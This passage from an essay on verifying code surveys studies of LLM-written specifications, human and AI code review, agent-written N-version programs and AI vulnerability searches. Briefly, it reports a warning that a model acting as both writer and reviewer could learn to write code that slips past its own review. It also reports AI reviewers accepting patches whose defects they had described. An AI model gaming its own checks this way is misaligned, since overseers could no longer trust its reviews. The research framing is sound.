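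Having a model write the specification doesn't remove the problem, especially if the model sees the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement together with a faulty program. The models wrote a usable specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Many of the other specifications at least failed verification. When a faulty program did pass, the most common reason was that the specification described the buggy behavior, which accounted for 82% of such cases with GPT-5.5. Model-written tests fail in the same way when the model copies the expected outputs from the code.

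Developers can test a specification before relying on it by checking whether the verifier can derive a few known answers from it. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), this check exposed a postcondition written by Claude Opus 4.5 that wrongly allowed any result below −1. Developers can also break the program on purpose, as in mutation testing, and see whether it still verifies. That would expose both the missing rule about repeated requests and the weakness in the sorting specification above.

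### When the specification is easier to judge than the code

The usual reply to this objection is that a specification can be much shorter than the program and change less often. The two conditions for sorting stay the same whichever algorithm a developer picks. The main theorem about lean-zip is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any compression level and any input under one gibibyte (about a billion bytes). A reviewer can read that in a minute without looking at the 32,000 lines of proof. Like other round-trip checks, the theorem doesn't require the data to shrink, but that gap is easy to see in such a short statement.

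I think the reply works well for compilers, cryptography, file formats, data structures and network protocols. Even there, a short claim can rely on long definitions. CompCert's central claim fits in a sentence but depends on definitions of C and of each processor, and Csmith exposed an omission in one of them.

Machine-checked proof works badly for software whose rules are as long as its code. A payroll program has to follow hundreds of tax rules and exceptions, so a complete specification would be about as hard to check as the program, and it would change with every new law. The requirements for a shop's website change whenever somebody has a new idea. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a search result relevant. A program that connects to another company's undocumented system can only be as correct as its author's guesses about that system.

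A partial specification can still help in these cases. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that one well-chosen rule about a whole class (a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it) can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. It is worth proving that the payroll program never makes the same payment twice, even if nobody specifies the rest of the program.

### A specification for the file function

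Here is a specification that excludes the leak in `read_user_file`:

```dafny
method ReadUserFile(fs: FileSystem, user: string, name: string)
    returns (r: Result)
  requires IsAccount(user)
  ensures
    var file := Resolve(fs, "/srv/files/" + user + "/" + name);
    r == (if file in OwnFiles(fs, user)
          then Success(Contents(fs, file)) else Refused)
```

`Resolve` follows every `..` and every link to find the file's real location, and `OwnFiles` is the set of files located in the user's folder. When Alice asks for `../bob/notes.txt`, the file is outside her set, so the method has to return `Refused`. The original function returns Bob's notes, so there is no valid proof that it meets the specification. A function that refuses everything also fails, because a request for Alice's own `notes.txt` has to succeed. The method returns `Refused` for both missing files and other people's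 files, so Alice can't learn from a refusal which files Bob has.

There is still a tiny leak. Alice can find out whether Bob's folder contains a link called `x` that points to her notes, because `../bob/x` returns the notes if the link exists and a refusal if it doesn't. Noninterference would rule this out by requiring the same result in any two file systems where Alice's folder is the same, but somebody has to decide whether the leak matters.

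The specification is also longer than the three lines of Python it replaces, even without the definitions of `Resolve` and `OwnFiles`. Like `UserPath`, it saves effort only if every file request goes through it.

Finally, `fs` stands for a file system that doesn't change while the method runs. On a real server, an attacker who can edit Alice's folder might replace a file with a link to Bob's notes after the method checks the file but before it opens it. Alice would then get Bob's notes, even though the proof would still be valid.

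## How accurately people review code

Most programs have not been proved correct, and tools can't check code against rules such as a shop's refund policy unless someone writes them down. Projects therefore also rely on people to read the code. How many problems a reader finds depends on how long they spend and what they are looking for.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a strict form of review used at IBM. A team of about four people, usually a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester, inspects a design or a finished piece of code. Each first studies the material alone, using lists of the errors that recent inspections found most often. Then they meet, and one of them talks through the logic while the others look for errors. They don't discuss fixes. A session lasts at most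 two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that. The moderator later checks that the programmer has fixed every error, and if the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 lines under this system. Inspections of the design and the code together found 82% of the errors that anyone found. Unit tests found the other 18%, and nobody found any more during acceptance testing or the first six months of use. This result comes from one small project, and the total leaves out errors that nobody noticed. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

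Inspections are slow. For operating systems and similar code, Fagan suggests 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, 1,000 lines take each person about 15 hours, or nearly 60 hours for a team of four. Aetna's program was simpler, and the team covered it about four times as fast.

In a typical pull request today, one or two people read the patch on their own and leave comments on a web page. There is no moderator, and nobody checks that they have read every branch of the code. We can therefore infer little from Fagan's 82% about how much such a review catches.

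### The claim that reviews don't find bugs

Most of the problems reviewers point out make code harder to understand and change, but aren't bugs. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) examined nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 by students. About 75% of the defects, such as unclear names, missing comments and code in the wrong place, had no effect on what the program visibly did. The programmers had already tested their code, so some of the bugs were gone before the review began.

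Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), sorted 570 review comments from Microsoft. The largest group, 29%, suggested improvements to code that worked. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small mistakes in logic, and five comments were about security. Yet 44% of the programmers in their survey gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code.

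In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) argued from similar data at Microsoft that reviews often fail at their stated purpose. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and even fewer pointed to one serious enough to block the change.

These percentages don't support the title. If a reviewer finds the only bug in a patch and also makes nine remarks about names, only 10% of the comments concern a defect, but the reviewer has found every bug. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* makes this objection and adds that with four comments per review, more than half of reviews would point to a possible defect. If each comment independently has a 15% chance of doing so, the figure is 48%, which is still high. In the company that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, about 20% of 388 defects, or eight or nine per review, affected how the program worked,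 in code that its developers had already tested.

Reviews also have other purposes. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same thing, in which adding a feature took 28% longer in the worse-structured one. So comments about structure can save time even if they never prevent a crash. At Microsoft, programmers also used reviews to learn from each other and to make sure more than one person knew each part of the code.

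Another common argument is that programmers write better code when they expect a colleague to read it. One manager told Bacchelli and Bird that explaining code to peers "drives a higher standard of coding". This is plausible, but it is one person's opinion. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) mentions research in which components with a high share of reviewed changes tended to need fewer fixes after release. The reason could be more careful authors, reviewers who catch bugs, or well-run teams that both review more and write better code.

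None of this gives a detection rate for modern reviews, because nobody knows how many bugs the reviewers missed. To measure the rate, researchers have to use code whose flaws they already know.

### Experiments with known vulnerabilities

In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Reviewers may therefore differ partly in how readily they report a problem, much as a static analyzer can find more bugs by reporting more doubtful cases.

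Those developers knew that they were looking for vulnerabilities. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, instead asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, for an ordinary review of about 140 lines of Java. The code managed employees' vacations. One version built a database query like this:

```java
"SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"
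```

If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as the ID, the condition is true for every employee, and the query returns all of them. This is SQL injection, a vulnerability that appears in textbooks. The other version failed to reject negative numbers, which a user could exploit.

Of the 80 people given the code with the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) noticed the problem with negative numbers, although both flaws come from trusting what the user typed. The flaw in `read_user_file` is also a textbook pattern, so it is probably easier to find than a missing rule about refunds.

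The researchers then revealed that the code had a vulnerability, without saying which, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the problem with negative numbers, but 60 of the 146 participants never found the vulnerability in their code. No comparison group took a second look without the warning, so extra time may explain some of the improvement. But the code also contained an ordinary bug that about half of the participants had missed, and nobody found it on the second look. This suggests that the warning mattered more than the time, though people searching for a vulnerability may have ignored other bugs.

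A second experiment tested the effect of instructions with separate groups. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people a 160-line change for registering users on a website. It had two vulnerabilities. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups:

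| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems (41) | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist (35) | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change (41) | 46% | 68% |

Reviewers who got security instructions found vulnerabilities about four and a half times as often as those who didn't. Reviewers without the instructions had 66 chances to find one of the two vulnerabilities and succeeded in 8 (12%), while the rate in the other groups was 54%. The paper describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

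One sentence of instruction therefore had a very large effect. Many reviewers evidently knew enough to find these flaws but were not thinking about security. When the researchers asked people in the first group why they had missed the password, they most often said they had been focusing on something else. For missing the MD5 flaw, they most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience.

But even with the instruction, 54% of the reviewers missed a password in a log file, which makes their false acceptance rate for that flaw 54%. If they never objected to harmless code, their approval would multiply the odds that a change was free of the flaw by about 1.9. Under the same assumption, approval in an ordinary review, with a false acceptance rate of 97%, would multiply them by 1.03. Two instructed reviewers would both miss the flaw 29% of the time if their mistakes were independent. They would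 probably both miss it more often than that, since a flaw that one person overlooks is likely to be hard for the next person too.

These figures come from volunteers who reviewed unfamiliar code on a website. Colleagues who know the project might do better. But every change in the experiment had two vulnerabilities, and a reviewer who reads the same reminder on hundreds of harmless patches may stop paying attention to it.

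### Size, order and checklists

Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files, but the drop is only noticeable from about 20 files. Knowing the code seems to matter more. Authors considered 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before, and 67% by the reviewer's third review of it.

Reading speed also matters. According to Entropic Thoughts, which cites the book *Making Software*, reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes during their first hour of reviewing in a day, as long as they read no more than about 300 lines an hour. That reading speed is twice the pace of Fagan's meetings for systems code. At 300 lines an hour, a 3,000-line patch takes ten hours to review, and few reviewers will spend that long.

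If reviewers' attention fades during an ordinary review as it does in an inspection, the files they read last get the least attention. Bacchelli and Bird noticed that some reviewers start with the files they know best. This makes a change easier to understand, but it could leave the unfamiliar files, which need the most concentration, for the end.

The checklists in the 2022 experiment made no significant difference, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to the change. Braz and colleagues cite one earlier study of students in which a checklist led to more findings and half as many false ones, and others that found no significant difference. Part of the problem may be that people don't use checklists. The company that Mäntylä and Lassenius visited had a 90-item checklist that some employees didn't know existed. Unlike these checklists, Fagan's reflected the errors the same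 organization had recently made.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Agents now write many of the patches that people are supposed to review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked at 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 16% had a comment from a person. Some maintainers will have read a patch and merged it without commenting, so the share reviewed by a person is higher than 16%.

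In projects that received pull requests from both AI agents and humans, people commented on a similar share of each, 30.1% of those by agents and 30.8% of those by humans. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Excluding commands to AI tools and other automated systems, people left about 43 comments per 100 pull requests by agents and 74 per 100 by humans.

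That looks like less scrutiny, but there are other explanations. Duma and colleagues didn't account for the size of the pull requests, and a small change needs fewer comments. Many of the remaining comments just say "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). And a reviewer who tells an agent to fix something may have found the problem by reading the code carefully.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Code, Less Reuse* that reviewers overlook one weakness of agents, their tendency to write new functions instead of using existing ones. For each pull request, they compared every new function with every function already in the project and recorded the highest similarity, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. The researchers also had a language model classify the emotions in review comments. Comments on agents' pull requests were more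 often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry or disgusted.

Huang and colleagues suspect that code that looks right makes reviewers less watchful, but their evidence is thin. They measured similarity in only one project and emotions across many, so they didn't show that reviewers were friendly about the duplicated code itself. Taking the highest similarity also penalizes pull requests that add many functions, because each function is another chance of a close match. They report no significance test for the emotions. Reviewers may also see no point in getting angry at a machine, and if a quarter of the comments are commands to AI tools, we would expect a neutral tone.

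Duplicated code is a problem because a developer who fixes a bug in one copy may not know about the other. The duplication is also hard for a reviewer to spot, since the patch usually doesn't include the existing function.

### Automation bias

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) gives psychological reasons to expect worse reviews of AI-written code. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. But a reviewer can approve an AI-written patch that already passes its tests without understanding it, while believing that they do. People are bad at noticing when they don't understand something. In experiments, they overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers.

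Spinellis adds that language models produce likely-looking text, so their mistakes look plausible. People also tend to trust automated systems too much and check their output less than they should, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems the system didn't mention.

The point about understanding is the most convincing, but it applies to every review. Bacchelli and Bird found that people reviewing colleagues' code had the most difficulty understanding the change, and often walked over to ask the author. Code written by an agent adds a new problem, because it may have no author who ever understood it. The agent can answer questions about its patch, but its answers can be plausible and wrong, just as its code can.

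The argument from plausible mistakes is weaker. People's mistakes also look plausible, at least to the people who make them, and in the 2022 experiment, which involved no AI, reviewers doing ordinary reviews missed most of the flaws. Careful reviewers can also find mistakes in code that looks right. The maintainers who judged AI-written patches for SWE-bench rejected about half of those that had passed the tests, although often for style.

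Spinellis also expects junior programmers to be more at risk. That may be true, but in the 2021 experiment, years of professional experience had no significant effect on whether people found the vulnerability. People who reviewed code more often were more likely to find it.

The evidence Spinellis cites for automation bias comes from other fields. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same faulty patch and tell only one group that an AI wrote it. Duma and colleagues compared different patches, and the SWE-bench maintainers didn't know who wrote the patches they reviewed, so neither result shows whether the bias exists in code review. Knowing that an AI wrote the code could also make some reviewers more suspicious.

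Following Spinellis's advice to "try to be even more vigilant" is unlikely to be enough. Braz and colleagues asked all the participants in the 2022 experiment to take the review as seriously as possible, and of the 33 who got no other instruction, one noticed the password in the log.

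## How accurately AI models review code

Many teams now have an AI model review every patch because it can do so in minutes. Its accuracy depends on the information it has, its instructions and who wrote the code.

A modern AI reviewer is a coding agent whose job is to judge a patch instead of writing one:

1. It receives the patch, a description of the patch's purpose and a copy of the repository (the project's files and their history).
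2. It reads the changed lines and searches the repository for other code that they affect.
3. If it can run commands, it may run the project's tests or write new ones.
4. It gives a verdict (accept or reject) or a list of findings, usually with the most serious first.

A reviewer of `read_user_file` could call the function with `../bob/notes.txt` and report that it returned Bob's notes.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early system from June 2024, pointed out mistakes in code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that it was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. Most early AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it the whole repository and let it run code.

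AI reviewers still read code far more than they run it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study done mostly at Microsoft, Yang, He and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%.

### Verdicts on patches that had passed their tests

The most detailed measurement of verdicts is the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues from November 2026. It used 90 patches that coding agents had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Under the stronger SWE-ABS tests, 60 were wrong and 30 were correct. After the reviews, the researchers rechecked every label against written rules and changed 11, mostly because a test required a detail that the issue didn't mention. That left 55 wrong and 35 correct.

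Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the repository and run their own tests, but had no internet access and didn't see the official fix or the grading tests. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
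|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

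Opus improved very little beyond medium effort, while the two cheaper models kept improving. The researchers had registered their plan for Opus in advance, so its results are stronger evidence than those for the other two. At low effort, the small number of correct patches rejected overstates how well the models judge code, because some reviews involved no thinking and all of those accepted the patch.

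If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, as in the first section, review by Opus raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83.3% to 87.5% at low effort and 91.2% at high effort. If half of the incoming patches are wrong, that share is only 67.5% at high effort.

The main doubt about these results is whether all 55 patches were really wrong. The researchers had Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required the behavior that the failing test checked. It answered yes for 6 patches, no for 32, and unclear for 14; the other three had no failing test. When reviewing the patches at high effort, Opus had accepted 1 of the 6 and 17 of the 32. Some of its apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable decisions, like accepting the Django patches that fail only if the database password is a number. Excluding those 32 patches, Opus accepted 8 of the remaining 23 (35%), and the sample is too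 small to show that more effort helps. However, Opus was judging the tests used to grade its own reviews, and nobody checked its answers.

The original labels indicate the opposite. Measured against them, Opus at high effort accepted 55% of wrong patches and rejected 5 of the 30 correct ones.

The models often noticed the defect and accepted the patch anyway. Across all nine settings, they accepted a wrong patch 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the written feedback described the defect that made it wrong. A team that automatically merges accepted patches would miss this feedback, but a person reading it might still act on it.

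Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes during training. Given only the issue text, it reproduced 67% of the fixes' changed lines that didn't appear in that text. This doesn't seem to have improved its reviews. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix, and 31% when it could reproduce only part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the memorized fix, or the wrong patches for those issues may have been harder to judge. The results could be different for private code that isn't in any model's training data.

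Shen develops a tool that uses an AI reviewer to decide which changes can go through, which is a competing interest. However, the paper's conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does little to promote the tool.

### Models that reject correct code

Jin and Chen found nearly the opposite problem in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026). They gave five models descriptions of more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether each program met its description. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows how often three of the models rejected correct programs from HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

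| What the prompt asked for | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 26.2% | 26.2% | 25.6% |
| A verdict and an explanation | 58.5% | 34.1% | 23.2% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 73.2% | 36.0% | 34.1% |

In exchange, GPT-4o's acceptance of faulty programs fell from 2.4% to zero. The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation didn't lead the models to reject programs. Being asked for a fix may simply lead them to assume that the code is faulty.

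When the models rejected correct code, 48% of their explanations claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the description.

Several differences from Jin and Chen's tests could explain why the Claude 5.5 models rejected so few correct patches. The Claude models could run code, and 216 of their 232 rejections came with a reproduction, such as an input and the output it produced. A model that has to produce a failing input will drop some false reports of errors. The prompt also specified which problems justified a rejection. Finally, the Claude models are much newer than most of the models Jin and Chen tested.

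The difference in false acceptances probably comes from the code. Jin and Chen's faulty programs were short functions with simple bugs, while every wrong Django patch had already passed a test suite. The experiments differ in all these ways, so they can't show how much each one matters. But GPT-4o's increase from 26% to 73% came from the prompt alone.

When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen also ran tests on both versions. They overruled the model if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse. This reduced the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, though false acceptances rose slightly for most models. The method relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, and reviewers of new code often don't have tests that good.

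### Comparing models with human reviewers

Most commercial AI reviewers write comments instead of giving a verdict. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo's comments with 447 suggestions by human reviewers on open-source pull requests. GPT-4 Turbo made only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions, or 23% counting partial matches, even though it suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as they did.

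The researchers were able to judge 269 of the model's other comments and considered 43% of them meaningful. In one pull request, the code was supposed to shorten two lists of website addresses if they got too long, but it stored the shortened second list in the variable for the first. The model flagged this bug, which the human reviewers had missed. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and was given one file at a time, although giving it more files lowered the overlap further.

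A low overlap doesn't show which reviewer is better, because the model and the people may be finding different problems. To measure what reviewers miss, Yang, He and their team collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the merge, and developers had found the other half later. The team gave the AI reviewers the pull request that introduced each bug, without telling them there was one.

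Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found later, counting only its first five findings. The average was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. Large patches made bugs harder to find, as they do for people. Misleading code comments or patch descriptions also fooled some agents.

Results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 tasks from two large private Microsoft repositories than on the open-source projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so a reviewer needed to know more about the rest of the system. Models may also have seen some of the open-source code and its later fixes in training.

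Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs. They built the benchmark so that people had already caught all of one half of these bugs, and Opus caught 64.2% of the other half. The calculation also assumes that people review just as carefully when they can see a model's comments. Crupi and colleagues cite an experiment with 29 professional developers that suggests otherwise. Those who started from an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere.

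The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, and nobody checked how many of the others were real.

### Few false alarms or few misses

Like the makers of static analyzers, OpenAI accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms when it trained the reviewer in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a comment should maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

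For example, suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes, a false alarm costs another 5, and catching the bug now saves an hour. If *p* is the probability that the comment is right, its value in minutes is

60*p* − 10 − 5(1 − *p*) = 65*p* − 15

This is positive if *p* is above 23%. If catching the bug would save eight hours, a 4% chance is enough. A comment that saves one minute by correctly pointing out a typo isn't worth making. So a reviewer should report a possible security hole on much weaker evidence than it would need to report a minor bug.

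By contrast, OpenAI designs the automatic checks it uses to train models to write code to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, because a false alarm during training doesn't waste a developer's time.

Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. Google counts a warning as an effective false positive if the developer doesn't act on it, so up to 47% of the comments would be effective false positives by that standard. Google's limit for analyzers is 10%, but those analyzers mostly look for simpler problems.

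In March 2026, Anthropic released a slower and more expensive reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank what remains by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. At Anthropic, the reviewer found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 7.5 on average, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

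Both companies are describing their own products, and neither says what share of bugs its reviewer misses. The 1% figure doesn't measure this, because a reviewer that reported one obvious bug and missed 99 others would have no incorrect findings. OpenAI tested how many known bugs its reviewer finds, but it used only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The test therefore leaves out any bugs that both reviewers miss.

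An AI reviewer can miss most bugs even when most of its comments are rated useful. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it found 8.1% of the bugs. The best systems in the test found about a third. They used older models than Opus 5 and mostly worked from the changed lines without exploring the repository.

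Engineers' ratings can also be wrong. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) describes dismissing comments on her own code, then discovering after an hour of investigation that the reviewer had been right. Someone with less time would have marked those comments as incorrect. A wrong comment may also go unmarked because nobody investigates it.

### Whether a second model helps

Two AI reviewers, like two human ones, may overlook the same flaws. In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort accepted 47% of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 51%. If their mistakes were independent, both would have accepted about 24% of the patches, but both accepted 21, or 38%. Requiring both to accept a patch would therefore help a little, but much less than it would if their mistakes were independent. The models may share mistakes partly because they come from the same company.

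Researchers have known about this problem since 1986, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same program, which decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. In tests on a million random inputs, programs failed on the same input significantly more often than chance would predict. This weakened the case for N-version programming, in which several programs run side by side and a majority vote decides the output.

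*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages, using various models. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 inputs expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The group average is misleading, because 68% of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, while the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, slightly more than a single program. Like differential testing, voting doesn't catch mistakes that the programs share. Review also misses a mistake if the writer and the reviewer misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

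A second model can also make correct code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 contest problems and review their own and each other's work. The reviewer couldn't run any code and had to submit either the original program or a new version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
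|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The reviewer's skill at these problems therefore mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code. GPT-5.5 improved its own programs but made Opus's worse. In one case, it replaced a working method for calculating medians with one that failed. Opus had written only ten wrong programs that a reviewer could fix and 106 correct ones that a reviewer could break, so even an equally careful reviewer would have had less to gain. Opus alone cost about half as much as GPT-5.5 with Opus as its reviewer, and was correct slightly more often.

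In at least one fix, Opus only removed formatting marks that had kept the grader from reading the program, which didn't require better reasoning. The damage also depended on the setup, since a reviewer that had to rewrite the program couldn't just leave a comment. Fewer correct programs would probably have broken if Xiang and colleagues had let the writer test each objection before changing anything.

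Most AI reviews of AI-written code come from the product that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 pull requests by AI agents that had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the pull request reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269, with some getting both. Different products may also run the same model.

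OpenAI's writer and reviewer are also the same model, and Trębacz warns that it could learn to write code that gets past its own review. OpenAI says the reviewer remains similarly effective on code written by Codex and by people. Authors act on 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written ones. But in the test with known bugs, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code. It may be overlooking the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, or Codex's remaining bugs may be harder to find.

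## Vulnerability reports and the demonstrations that confirm them

As the request for Bob's notes showed, one repeatable run can confirm that a program has a vulnerability, but no practical number of runs can confirm that it has none. Security researchers call an input or short program that triggers a vulnerability a proof of concept. Whoever receives a vulnerability report still has to triage it, which means working out whether the problem is real, whether the project already knows about it and how urgent it is. Projects express urgency as a severity, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains the scale for Firefox. A vulnerability has high severity if normal user behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. It has moderate severity if the victim also has to do something unusual and complicated, and low severity if it's far from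 causing harm. Mozilla reserves "critical" for high-severity flaws that are already public or that attackers are using.

A proof of concept can work and still not show a vulnerability. Suppose someone calls `read_user_file` directly with `user` set to `bob` and gets Bob's notes. Anyone who calls the function this way gets the same result, but the site sets `user` after login, so Alice can't use the site to read Bob's notes. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, a Mozilla engineer said that most false alarms from the company's AI search were of this kind. For example, the model had turned on a setting meant only for testing.

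A proof of concept also isn't a complete attack. Firefox handles web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker usually has to combine several vulnerabilities. Mozilla generally doesn't investigate whether an attacker could exploit a particular memory error, which leaves more time for finding other bugs. If a sanitizer detects a use-after-free, for instance, Mozilla rates it high severity and fixes it.

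### What AI searches have found

Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database library, in October 2024, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. A single find doesn't show how many flaws an agent misses or how often it is wrong.

The US defense research agency DARPA planted flaws in real programs for its AI Cyber Challenge so that it could count how many the competing systems missed. At the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of C and Java without human help. Teams earned points for proving that a vulnerability existed as well as for finding and patching it, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched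 43. News reports from the event give 77% because the organizers first counted 70 planted flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37%, according to DARPA.

The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C, according to CyberScoop. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that three of those 11 patches came without a demonstration of the flaw.

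In 2026, AI companies and maintainers began searching widely used software for vulnerabilities on a much larger scale. In February, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search Firefox for two weeks. The search covered nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports with test cases that crashed the browser, though it was not sure that every crash was a security problem. According to Anthropic, Mozilla counted 22 of the bugs as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high severity.

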